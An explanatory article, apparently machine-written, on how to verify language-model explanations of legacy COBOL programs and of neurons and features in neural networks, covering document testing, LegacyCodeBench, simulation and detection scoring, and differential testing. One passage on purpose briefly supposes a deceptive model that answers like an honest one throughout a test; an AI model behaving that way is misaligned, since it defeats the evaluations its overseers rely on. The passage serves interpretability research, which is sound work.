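# Verifying machine-generated explanations of legacy code and neural networks

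## Legacy programs, neural networks and what an explanation of each claims

Verifying a machine-generated explanation means finding out whether what a language model wrote about another system is true. An explanation here is any statement, in prose, code or a diagram, of what a system or one of its parts does. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the system actually computes, regardless of how plausible it sounds. The problem arises mainly with legacy programs and neural networks. Banks, insurers and governments depend on old programs whose authors left without documenting them. AI developers build neural networks by training, an automatic process that adjusts up to billions of numbers without recording what the numbers do. Language models can explain both kinds of system faster than people can, but there is usually no trusted description to check their explanations against.

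### Legacy programs

*Model-Driven Legacy System Modernization at Scale* (2026) uses "legacy" for long-standing, stable systems that a business depends on and only a few experts still understand, though the term has no fixed criterion. Many of these systems are written in COBOL, a business language that dates from 1959 and reads somewhat like English. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (Lei, Zou and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 220 billion lines of COBOL in use.

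A COBOL file has four divisions. The identification division names the program, the environment division describes the machine and its devices, the data division declares each variable with its type and size, and the procedure division holds the instructions. Those instructions sit in named paragraphs, which other parts of the program run by name, much as a Java program calls a function. An insurer's program might contain these lines:

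```
COMPUTE PREMIUM = BASE-RATE * RISK-FACTOR
IF PREMIUM > 5000
    MOVE 5000 TO PREMIUM
END-IF
```

The program calculates a premium by multiplying a base rate by a risk factor and capping the result at 5,000. Suppose a language model reads the code and writes that the premium is the base rate multiplied by the risk factor. This explanation is clear and correct for most customers, but it omits the cap.

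Real summaries have gaps of this sort. Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization*, ran an automated coverage check on COBOL summaries by the model Claude Sonnet 3.5. The check flagged omissions in 8 pieces of code, and mainframe experts confirmed them. Three summaries left out the handling of file errors, three missed conditional branches for edge cases, and two described data-validation rules incompletely. (The text gives the sample as 100 pieces, but the results table covers 30, and the 8 are 27% of the smaller number.)

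The missing cap is at least visible in the code. *AgentModernize* (2026), which describes a team of language-model agents for modernising old software, distinguishes explicit rules, written in conditionals or comments, from implicit ones, which a reader must infer from default values, exception handlers or dependencies between modules. If a second program applied the cap overnight, a summary of the first program alone could not include it. Kalohia (2026), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I*, describes business logic scattered this way across programs and data definitions. Kalohia's pipeline combined conventional code analysis with a language model and reached 93% agreement with expert-written rules on a financial system of 3.4 million lines, a high figure that leaves out any rule the experts also missed.

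The source code mostly lacks a reliable explanation of what it does. Lei and colleagues searched 2,316 functions in 14 open-source COBOL projects for comments that explained the code correctly. Two reviewers agreed that 243 of the functions had such comments. In company systems, later programmers have often changed the code without the original developers' help, and each change can make the original intent harder to see.

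### Neural networks

A neural network is also a program. It performs a long series of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear steps between them, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies by. Unusually for a program, no one wrote these numbers, although anyone who has the file can read them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Their survey covers mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations.

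Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. An activation is the number or vector that some part of the network produces on a given input. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, and its activation is one number. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as multiplying one fixed vector by its activation and adding the result to a running total that later layers take as input. An attention head is a component that carries information from one token's position to another's.

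A feature is a direction in the activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning, such as "the colour blue". Barez and colleagues say that a feature should correlate with its concept and that strengthening or suppressing it should change the related behaviour. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first network's activations. As Anthropic's interpretability researchers describe it on the Transformer Circuits Thread, one layer of the autoencoder translates the activations into a larger set of features, and another tries to rebuild the original activations from them. Training penalises rebuilding errors and heavy use of features, so that only a few features are active at a time. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and the connections between them that is said to carry out a particular task.

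Researchers disagree about which of these units an explanation should describe. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is the wrong unit because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, a much-cited neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. On this view, researchers must separate the activations into features before they can interpret them, and sparse autoencoders are a tool for doing so.

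In late 2026 several researchers returned to studying individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" in one open model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata warns that the estimate depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the output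 and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This result doesn't rule out a neuron doing unrelated jobs on different occasions.

Readable neurons would not make a network's explanation short. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they measured, and the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The dispute complicates checking explanations, because a statement about a network may fail a test either because it is false or because it divides the network in the wrong places.

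### The comparison with reverse engineering

Software engineers have long had to understand programs without documentation, and sometimes without source code. A compiler turns source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that generally lacks the programmer's names and comments. Reverse engineers start from the binary and work out what the program does. In June 2022, Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compared interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a binary. In this comparison, the network's weights correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs it, its activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature to a variable.

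Nobody can understand a large network by tabulating what it does, because the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Programmers avoid the same problem by reading the code, which is a finite description of the program's behaviour on all inputs. But a reader can't interpret an instruction such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y represent, so a reverse engineer has to divide the memory into variables and work out what each one means. Olah concludes that breaking activations into separately understandable pieces is arguably the central task of interpretability, ahead of finding modules. He calls the prospect of a program with no coherent variables in memory "terrifying", and considers it worse than a program written as one giant function.

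Legacy COBOL is much easier in this respect. The source already has a variable named PREMIUM, and although decades of changes can make a name misleading, it gives the reader a starting point.

*Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's notes of a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona, describes how Yona works in practice. He rarely tries to recover a whole program. He runs it on many inputs to see how it behaves, guesses how it works inside, and looks for inputs on which rival guesses would give different results. To find the code that checks a serial number, for instance, an engineer can set a breakpoint, a forced pause, at every place where the program opens a pop-up window, and then enter a wrong number. Yona also tries to think like the programmer who wrote the code.

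One "big disanalogy" in the notes is that software usually represents its inputs in standard, familiar ways, while finding out how a network represents anything takes great effort. Thinking like the programmer also fails, because no programmer wrote a network's weights. In an overview of circuit research on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath prefer to compare models to living organisms, whose mechanisms also emerged without anyone intending them. Researchers have meanwhile put somewhat less emphasis on complete reverse engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team, which long worked towards fully decomposing networks, has moved much of its effort to nearer-term safety research.

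### Differences that affect checking

The premium program always returns the same amount for the same record, and one policy on which the program and the explanation disagree refutes the explanation. A network's arithmetic is just as definite once its weights and settings are fixed, but short descriptions of a network hardly ever fit it exactly. A sparse autoencoder gives only an approximate decomposition, and Tigges and colleagues treat a 2.9% rise in loss as modest. Anyone checking an explanation of a network has to decide how much misfit to accept, and careful researchers may disagree.

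The parts of a legacy program are also more clearly separated than those of a network. A COBOL paragraph has a name and a boundary, and a PERFORM statement shows where one paragraph runs another. Business logic does not always stay within those boundaries, as Kalohia's scattered rules show. In a network, one neuron can take part in many computations, and several components can contribute to the same one. Barez and colleagues point out that a researcher who has found a real mechanism for some behaviour often cannot tell whether it is sufficient or is one of several working together.

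The number of possible inputs may matter most. Suppose the data division gives BASE-RATE five digits before the decimal point and two after, and RISK-FACTOR one digit before and two after. The two fields then allow 10 billion combinations, which a computer can work through. (Real programs also read files and stored balances, so the true count is larger.) A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10 to the power of 470. Olah came to think that even realistic inputs vary in far too many ways to cover, though he once held something like the view that only realistic text matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, also stresses that transformers can behave in new ways outside their training data. Testing an explanation on one collection of text therefore supports it only for that kind of text.

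### Four things an explanation may claim

An explanation can describe a system's outputs, the conditions under which they occur, the internal steps that produce them, and their purpose. A single sentence often combines several of these claims, and each kind needs different evidence.

Claims about output are the easiest to test by running the system. With a base rate of 2,000 and a risk factor of 1.5, the faulty explanation predicts a premium of 3,000, which is what the program returns. The error shows up when the base rate is 4,000, because the explanation predicts 6,000 and the program returns 5,000.

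Running the system can also test claims about conditions, if someone tries inputs on which the condition makes a difference. If one policy in a thousand reaches the cap, a random sample of 100 policies will miss it about 90% of the time, and the faulty explanation will pass. The split between conditions and output has caused trouble in networks too. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" to the model's answer both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John, so a reader who took it for an account of what the neuron does would miss the output.

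Claims about internal steps are harder to check, because different steps can produce the same result. The insurer's program could multiply and then apply the cap, or it could look up each premium in a precomputed table, and comparing inputs and outputs can't distinguish the two. An engineer can read the COBOL source or watch the variables in a debugger. Reading a network's weights reveals little about its steps, so researchers rely on intervention, changing an internal state while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

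Claims about purpose are the hardest to verify. The cap of 5,000 may come from a regulation or a contract with a reinsurer, or it may be a temporary limit that somebody forgot to remove. The program behaves the same in every case, so running it cannot reveal the reason, but an engineer moving the system to a new platform needs to know whether the cap may be removed. Peng and Wang (2025) argue in *Code Digital Twin* that such reasons are often found only in developers' experience or in informal records such as code reviews, and that language models cannot reliably reconstruct them. This is a position paper, and models have improved since it was published. A better model may well guess the reason more often, but confirming the guess still requires evidence from outside the code, such as a statute, an old memo or a retired colleague's recollection.

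For a network, even the meaning of "purpose" is unclear. It could be the training pressure that produced a component, or the component's role in the whole, as a heart's role is to pump blood. It could also be an aim that the model itself pursues. Barez and colleagues count intents hidden from a model's outputs, such as deception, among the things that call for mechanistic analysis. Such an aim would have to exist somewhere in the running model, so experiments on the model's internal states can provide some evidence about it, whereas no experiment on the premium program can provide evidence about the reason for the cap. Outputs alone would be weak evidence, since a deceptive model may give the same answers as an honest one throughout a test.

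## Turning a written explanation into predictions and checking them

An explanation that makes a claim about outputs or conditions is also a prediction, and running the system shows whether the prediction holds. Many current checks involve only reading the explanation.

### Checks that run nothing

The simplest check compares a machine-written summary with one that a person wrote. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that two texts share. SentenceBERT, a small language model, turns each text into a vector and measures how close the vectors are. Researchers still use overlap measures for COBOL. In *CoSTAR*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to summarise COBOL sections and reported average relative gains of 25% to 54% on three such measures. They also evaluated accuracy and completeness separately on company code. An undocumented program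 usually has no human summary to compare with. Overlap is also a poor guide to whether a summary is true, since "capped at 5,000" and "capped at 50,000" share almost every character.

In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) measured how well such checks detect false statements. They took 180 methods from well-known Java projects and had three language models each write a comment for every method. They compared the 540 comments by hand with the code and the developers' own comments. At least half of the comments from StarCoder, an open model, contained a false statement, as did a third of GPT-3's and about a fifth of GPT-4's.

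Next they ran nine existing checks on the 141 GPT-3 comments that they could label without doubt. Four checks measured similarity, four looked for inconsistency between comment and code (two of them by asking GPT-3), and one came from research on false chatbot answers. None showed a statistically significant relationship with accuracy, and the lowest p-value was 0.156. BLEU and SentenceBERT did no better, even though they compared GPT-3's comments with the developers' own. A sample of 141 may be too small to reveal a weak relationship, and a current model would be a much better judge than GPT-3. However, a better judge would not improve the similarity measures.

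Colombo and colleagues, whose coverage check found omissions in COBOL summaries, designed a broader method for code that has no human summary. Llama 3.3, Grok 3 and a tool from the IT company Infosys each summarise the same code. A judge model compares the Llama and Grok summaries with the Infosys one, labels each pair "agree", "mostly agree" or "disagree", and gives each a score from 0 to 10. The method counts a disagreement as 0 and averages the two results, so one full agreement and one disagreement give 5, which calls for human review. It also subtracts a penalty when both comparisons end in disagreement, but this has no effect because the average is already 0, the lowest possible score.

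The method also uses perplexity and coverage. Perplexity is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the tokens it wrote. The method averages a score based on perplexity with the agreement score, then multiplies the result by the coverage score so that a fluent summary with large gaps ranks low.

If two models' summaries contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models can make the same mistake. Suppose each of three models overlooks the premium cap 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three overlook it in 0.8% of cases, but if they overlook it for the same reason, the figure could approach 20%. The three systems here are prone to shared errors because they read the same code under similar instructions, with the same descriptions of any other paragraphs it calls. All three would therefore miss a rule that another program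 applies later. Colombo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect an error shared by all the generators and the judge.

The experiment used summaries from one model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, and scored them only on perplexity and coverage, so it didn't test agreement. The results table covers 30 pieces of code, with one summary for each. Experts accepted 16 of the 17 summaries that scored at least 7. They accepted 6 of the 10 that scored between 4 and 7, and none of the 3 that scored below 4. This ranking is promising, but the sample is small and not all the published scores follow from the published formula. For example, the formula gives about 0.7 for a summary with a perplexity of 7.8 and a coverage score of 7.0, but the paper reports 5.5. At most, the experiment supports using such scores to decide which summaries a person should read first.

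### Document testing

After the nine checks failed, Kang and colleagues tried running the code. They had sorted GPT-3's errors into four kinds. Some comments were wrong about how developers should use a method, and some referred to code that did not exist. Others misdescribed what happened in other methods that the code called, or misdescribed code that was directly visible. In one example of the last kind, the code was supposed to throw an exception when a parameter was not positive, according to the comment, but it returned the value "not a number". The last two kinds are errors about behaviour, which were the most common and can be exposed by a test.

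In document testing, a language model writes tests from a method's comment. It isn't given the method's body, because a model given the code might test what the code does and ignore the comment. It does receive the method's signature (its name and arguments), the class name, the constructors and a few existing tests, which show how to set up the necessary objects. The model first breaks the comment into properties of the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]", then writes three tests for each property. The pipeline adds the tests to the project's test suite, runs them and ignores any that don't compile.

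The tests can still miss an error if they use the wrong inputs. If a comment leaves out the premium cap, the model may not test a policy large enough to reach it, and all three tests might pass.

Kang and colleagues derive a score from the test results with Bayes' rule. Let p1 be the chance that a test passes when the comment is accurate, and p2 the chance when it is not. Each pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by p1/p2, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − p1)/(1 − p2). Taking logarithms and dividing by a constant gives a simple score:

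```
score = passes − w × failures
w = log((1 − p2) / (1 − p1)) / log(p1 / p2)
```

The paper mistakenly prints the ratio for w upside down. If 80% of tests pass for accurate comments and 60% for inaccurate ones, one failure offsets about 2.4 passes (w ≈ 2.4). The derivation assumes the tests are independent, but three tests of the same property are not. In the experiment, the score worked best with w above 10, so passes mainly broke ties. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that they labeled a comment inaccurate if it contained even one false statement.

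Tests passed more often for accurate comments than for inaccurate ones (p = 0.002), and the gap was larger for errors about behaviour. For those errors, the score reached a ROC-AUC of 0.67, meaning that a randomly chosen accurate comment had a 67% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one. Guessing would give 50%. Rejecting every comment that scored below 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, would have removed 46% of the inaccurate comments but also 28% of the accurate ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far behind current models, wrote the tests, so 0.67 is a poor guide to what the method could achieve now.

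Some of the failed tests were themselves wrong. One accurate comment carried a standard tag warning that a method was deprecated, meaning that developers might remove it in future. The language model misinterpreted this to mean that adding a value with the method would have no effect, which the comment never stated. Its test added a value and expected a count of 0, but the program correctly returned 1, so the test failed and counted against the comment. In another case, nearly all the tests failed because they tried to read a data file that didn't exist.

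Unlike a similarity score, a failed test can show a developer which sentence of an explanation is false. In the best example, according to a comment, a table lookup would return null (no value) for an unknown column. The generated test looked up a column named "UnknownCol", and the program threw an exception instead. A developer could confirm within a minute that the comment was wrong.

Kang and colleagues worked only with Java projects that already had tests. Old programs often have none, but the method performed about as well when EvoSuite, an automatic test generator for Java, supplied the examples. More fundamentally, document testing can only check what a comment states, so it won't test for file errors if the summary never mentions them.

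### LegacyCodeBench

*LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan M, 2026) applies a similar idea to COBOL but doesn't use a model to write the tests. The benchmark, which the firm Kalmantic Labs published in January 2026, contains 200 programs from public repositories, each 300 to 5,000 lines long. An AI tool documents each program, and the benchmark scores the documentation.

Half of the score comes from running the original program, in three steps:

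1. Software searches the documentation for sentences that fit fixed patterns, such as "X is calculated by multiplying Y by Z" or "When X exceeds Y, Z is set to W".
2. For each sentence it finds, it generates inputs, runs the original COBOL program on them and compares the output with the claim.
3. It divides the number of confirmed claims by the number of claims found.

If the patterns find fewer than three claims, a language model searches for more, though this can affect at most 15% of the score. Documentation with no testable claim receives zero for this half. Nikita and Thiyagarajan M call this the silence penalty, which is meant to stop tools from scoring well with vague text. Some errors, such as naming an input or output variable that does not exist, reduce the whole program's score to zero.

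Another 30% of the score measures coverage. A parser lists the program's business rules, data structures and external calls, and the benchmark checks whether the documentation contains similar wording. The last 20% measures form: the expected sections, valid line references, a suitable reading level and a high share of words that explain why the code does something rather than what it does.

| Tool | Total | Coverage (30%) | Form (20%) | Executed claims (50%) |
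|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy Insights | 92% | 94% | 96% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 96% | 78% | 91% |
| AWS Transform | 88% | 98% | 68% | 91% |
| IBM Granite 13B | 87% | 93% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 92% | 71% | 89% |

The paper's results contradict its conclusion that specialised COBOL tools (Legacy Insights and AWS Transform) "significantly outperform" general-purpose models. Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model, beat AWS Transform by two points, and the paper reports no significance test. On executed claims, which the paper describes as the most objective part of the score, the five tools are within two points of each other and Legacy Insights is not the best. Legacy Insights leads overall because of its score for form. If that part were removed and the other two kept their relative weights, AWS Transform would come first with about 94%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with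 93% and Legacy Insights with just under 92%.

The percentages for executed claims also mean less than they seem to. The patterns miss true claims in unusual wording, a limitation noted in the paper, so more claims are checked for tools that happen to write in the expected style. Because the score divides confirmed claims by claims found, documentation that makes a few safe statements and omits every difficult rule can still get full marks. Only the coverage part would penalise the omissions, and it relies on similarity of wording.

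The paper's example of a checkable claim is that PREMIUM is BASE-RATE multiplied by RISK-FACTOR. This is the same claim that was wrong for the program with a cap. The published procedure shows only one run for each claim, so the benchmark would accept the claim for that program unless the run happened to produce a premium above the cap.

The benchmark does not run database queries or calls to CICS, IBM's transaction-processing system, because they need a mainframe. Instead, software compares the documentation with 16 fixed patterns. Such calls are typical of the hardest group of 59 programs, which most resemble the systems banks want to replace. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so nobody knows whether 90% is better or worse than an experienced COBOL programmer would do.

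Smaller discrepancies suggest that the results need an independent rerun. The paper divides the 200 programs by difficulty into groups of 50, 41, 50 and 59, but on the project's web page Nikita and Thiyagarajan M give 80, 31, 30 and 59. For four of the five tools, the share of programs that passed exactly equals the average score, and the paper doesn't explain why. The code is public, so others can check the results.

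The benchmark's authors also have commercial ties to Hexaview Technologies, which makes the winning tool, Legacy Insights. One of the two authors, Thiyagarajan Maruthavanan, is a founder of Kalmantic. In August 2025, five months before the paper appeared, ThePrint carried a press release, *Hexaview Named an AI Strategic Implementation Partner* (2025), announcing that he had joined Hexaview's advisory board as Chief AI Advisor. In April 2026 the two companies announced a research partnership in *Hexaview Partners with Kalmantic AI Labs to Launch Managed Agentic Services*, a release published by Barchart. It quotes Kashi KS as Hexaview's Chief AI Officer, and AI Engineer's *Kalmantic Labs* profile lists Kashi KS as Kalmantic's co-founder and chief technology officer.

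The paper names Hexaview as the provider of Legacy Insights but does not disclose a connection. The release advertises a benchmark score of 94%, "twenty points ahead of GPT-4o", whereas the paper reports 92% and a lead of six points. These are reasons to give the ranking little weight, though they do not prove that the scores are wrong. The method of checking claims against the original program does not depend on the ranking, and others could use it with better inputs.

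### Predicting when a neuron fires

In interpretability, the best-known version of this approach comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, and to test those explanations. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. The researchers ran 50,000 texts through the small model and picked the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly. GPT-4 read these texts, with the activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. In a separate step, called simulation, GPT-4 received only the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

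The Pearson correlation r compares how two lists of numbers vary around their averages. With true activations a and simulated activations s, it is:

```
r = Σ(a − mean a)(s − mean s) / √( Σ(a − mean a)² × Σ(s − mean s)² )
```

The correlation r is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", an example from the research group EleutherAI. On five tokens its true activations are (0, 0, 8, 0, 2), with 8 for "stop" in "don't stop" and 2 for "stop" in "won't stop". Given an explanation that mentions only "don't", the simulator predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0). Both lists average 2. The numerator is 60 and the denominator is the square root of 48 × 80, or about 62, so r is about 0.97.

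The explanation missed one of two triggers but still received a nearly perfect score of 0.97, because large activations dominate the sum and the missed trigger's activation was small. The score also ignores scale, so a prediction of (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) would have received the same score.

In 2023, OpenAI, where the team worked, released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the model and reported that the vast majority scored badly. Just over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were "not very interesting". Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for neurons in one layer. When the researchers searched the same layer for directions that were easier to explain, the average rose to 0.718, so part of the problem was the choice of neurons as the unit to explain, rather than the explanations themselves.

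Even those scores came from a favourable selection of text. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample may contain almost no activity to predict. Researchers therefore add the passages that activate the neuron most, which makes the test practical but gives the strongest examples extra weight. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring explanation was "simply describing a correlation" and might fail on unfamiliar text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found high error rates and little or no causal effect, even for the explanations that had seemed most certain.

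### Detection and fuzzing

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues replaced the predicted numbers with yes-or-no answers. Features from a sparse autoencoder are zero on most tokens, so a good explanation mainly has to distinguish the tokens where a feature is active from those where it is not. Yes-or-no answers also take much less compute, because the scoring model doesn't have to produce a number for every token. This saving matters because a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features.

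In detection scoring, a model reads the explanation and several passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. Given the explanation "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", it should choose a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about The Lord of the Rings. In fuzzing scoring, each passage has some words marked, and the model judges whether those words activate the feature. (This is different from fuzzing in software testing, which means running a program on large numbers of random inputs.) A vague explanation such as "articles about football" could do well on detection because it identifies the right passages, but it doesn't indicate which words in them activate the feature.

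One way to score the answers is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive cases:

```
balanced accuracy = ½ × ( TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) )
```

TP and FN are the active cases that the explanation predicted correctly and incorrectly, and TN and FP are the inactive cases that it predicted correctly and incorrectly. Plain accuracy would be misleading for a rare feature, since a scorer that always predicts "inactive" would nearly always be right. Its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. In the "stop" example, the explanation correctly predicted one of two active tokens and all three inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is 75%. The missed token lowers balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points, though it barely affected the correlation.

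EleutherAI points out that an explanation can also be too broad, for example "the word stop" in any context. This mistake is harder to catch than an explanation that is too narrow. Random passages seldom contain the word, so the broad explanation correctly rejects nearly all of them and scores close to 100%. The test reveals the problem only if someone includes passages such as "the bus stop".

Rare features cause a related problem. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, which make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 3,200 tokens would contain no active case about 73% of the time, leaving yes-or-no scoring with nothing to test. Detection can avoid this by including passages that activate the feature, but the result then depends on which passages the researchers choose.

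That dependence is large. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored features from two language models repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. It measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, where a value below 0.5 is poor. When only the random selection of activating examples changed, the correlation for detection was 0.18 on one model and 0.07 on the other. For simulation, it was slightly below zero on both. The ten best-explained features in one selection overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. The low values could partly mean that the features differ little in quality, but then ranking them has little use anyway.

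Across four collections of text, the mean detection score on the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, which hid the movement of individual features up and down the ranking. Rewording an explanation without changing its meaning had little effect on detection scores, with reliability of 0.82 and 0.93, but fuzzing scores were much less reliable, at 0.24 and 0.27. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on fuzzing alone. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because a rule that doesn't use the explanation can match or beat model scorers on fuzzing items.

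The method closest to document testing uses new text written to fit the explanation. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write these passages, then runs them through the network and records whether the feature fires. For one feature in Google's Gemma 2 model, the interpretability website Neuronpedia offered a plausible description about coding syntax and web development, but a passage written to fit it produced an activation of 0. *SAEExplainer* described the feature as referring to the Dart programming language and its core library. A passage based on that description produced an activation of 135.54, compared with a previously recorded maximum of 80.589.

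He and colleagues use the results to train their explainer, preferring explanations whose passages activate the feature. For features not seen in training, 46% of the passages generated from its explanations activated the feature in one Gemma layer, against 21% for Neuronpedia's default explanations and 39% for GPT-5's. The test favours narrow explanations. "Stop after don't" would pass every time, because all the passages would contain "don't stop" and none would try "won't stop". The test also rewards an explainer for listing words that activate the feature, even if the list doesn't explain it correctly. Document testing also favours narrow explanations, because it tries only the cases that the text suggests.

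### True-or-false claims and scores of degree

Document testing, LegacyCodeBench and neuron scoring have the same basic structure. A person or program uses the explanation to predict what the system will do on particular inputs, the system runs on those inputs, and the results are compared with the predictions. The running system is the oracle, the source of right answers, so the method works even without trusted documentation.

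A prediction can fail because the explanation is wrong or because the explanation was mistranslated into a prediction, as happened when a model invented the property about the deprecated method. In software, a developer can usually tell which by reading the test next to the comment. This is harder for a neuron, because the only evidence may be a simulated activation of 10 where the true value was 8, and either the description or the simulator could have caused the error.

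A failed prediction also proves different things in the two fields. A single policy above the cap refutes the faulty explanation of the premium. LegacyCodeBench's 90% is an average over claims that are each true or false, so an engineer replacing the program would learn more from a list of the failed claims.

A correlation of 0.97 can't be broken down in this way. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses a strict reading, in which an explanation is a claim about all and only the inputs that activate the neuron. Very few short descriptions would meet that standard, and many that people find useful would fail it. How much error to accept depends on the explanation's purpose. An explanation that misses "won't stop" may be good enough for a rough map of what a model represents, but not for a monitor that has to catch every case.

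## Running the original and a substitute on the same inputs

Document testing and LegacyCodeBench check an explanation claim by claim, so they miss any rule the explanation leaves out. Differential testing is a broader check that requires a second program meant to behave like the original. An engineer runs both programs on the same inputs and compares everything they produce. An omitted rule shows up as a difference in output if some input triggers it.

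### Differential testing

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer maker DIGITAL tested C compilers this way. A computer can generate millions of test programs, but nobody has time to work out what each one should print. McKeeman's team instead ran each test through several compilers, which served as oracles for one another. If one result differed from the others, or a compiler crashed or got stuck, a person examined the test.

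The choice of inputs limits what such a comparison can find. Random characters rarely got past the part of a compiler that splits text into words and symbols, so the team worked up through seven levels of test, ending with programs that obeyed the rules of C and resembled real ones. Comparing the results also took judgement, because the C standard leaves some behaviour to the compiler and two different results can both be right. The team discarded tests that broke the standard and printed only a few digits of decimal numbers because it wasn't interested in rounding differences.

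A failing test was often 500 to 600 lines long, which made the fault hard to find. Software shortened it by trying 23 kinds of change, such as deleting a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and kept a change only if the test still failed. This often took 10,000 or more compilations and typically left a few lines.

McKeeman also recommended the method for retiring old software, where the replacement has to behave like the original to avoid upsetting existing users. The comparison flags every difference between their results, even when the new result is the correct one. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes engineers at Google similarly running two versions of a system on the same input.

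### Characterisation tests

An old program often has no second version to compare it with, so engineers can record its current outputs before changing it and compare later versions with that record. Feathers calls such records characterisation tests. In *Characterization Testing*, he shows how to write them for a method that seems to strip HTML-like tags from text. The engineer starts with a deliberately wrong expectation, such as that the input "plain text" produces null. The test fails, and the error message gives the actual result, "plain text". The engineer copies this result into the test so that it passes, then tries another input.

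The recorded behaviour includes any bugs. Given an empty pair of angle brackets, the method returns an empty text, and whether that is right depends on the context. Feathers once fixed a supposed bug and received complaints from users who relied on the old behaviour. He concludes that a system in production in a way "becomes its own specification". For the insurer's program, a characterisation test would store the capped premium of 5,000 for a base rate of 4,000 and a risk factor of 1.5, whether or not the cap should still exist.

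Engineers can easily write a test of this kind that can never fail. The ploeh blog's *empirical characterization testing* (2025) therefore recommends temporarily breaking the program, checking that the test fails, and then undoing the change. In the premium program, the engineer could delete the three lines that apply the cap. If every test still passes, none of them checks the cap, so they would also accept a replacement program without one.

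### Finding inputs that reach the cap

If one input in 1,000 reaches the cap, there is about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that 1,000 independent random tests will all miss it. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 tests, which a computer can run quickly. But if a rule requires two independent conditions, each this rare, the number rises to about 4.6 million.

Symbolic execution avoids this problem by working backwards from the program's branches. Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, in *KLEE*, describe a widely used tool for it. Applied to the premium program, such a tool would treat the base rate b and the risk factor r as unknowns, so that PREMIUM becomes the expression b × r. At the IF statement the program could go either way. The tool follows both paths and notes the condition for each:

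```
path 1:  b × r > 5000    output 5000
path 2:  b × r ≤ 5000    output b × r
```

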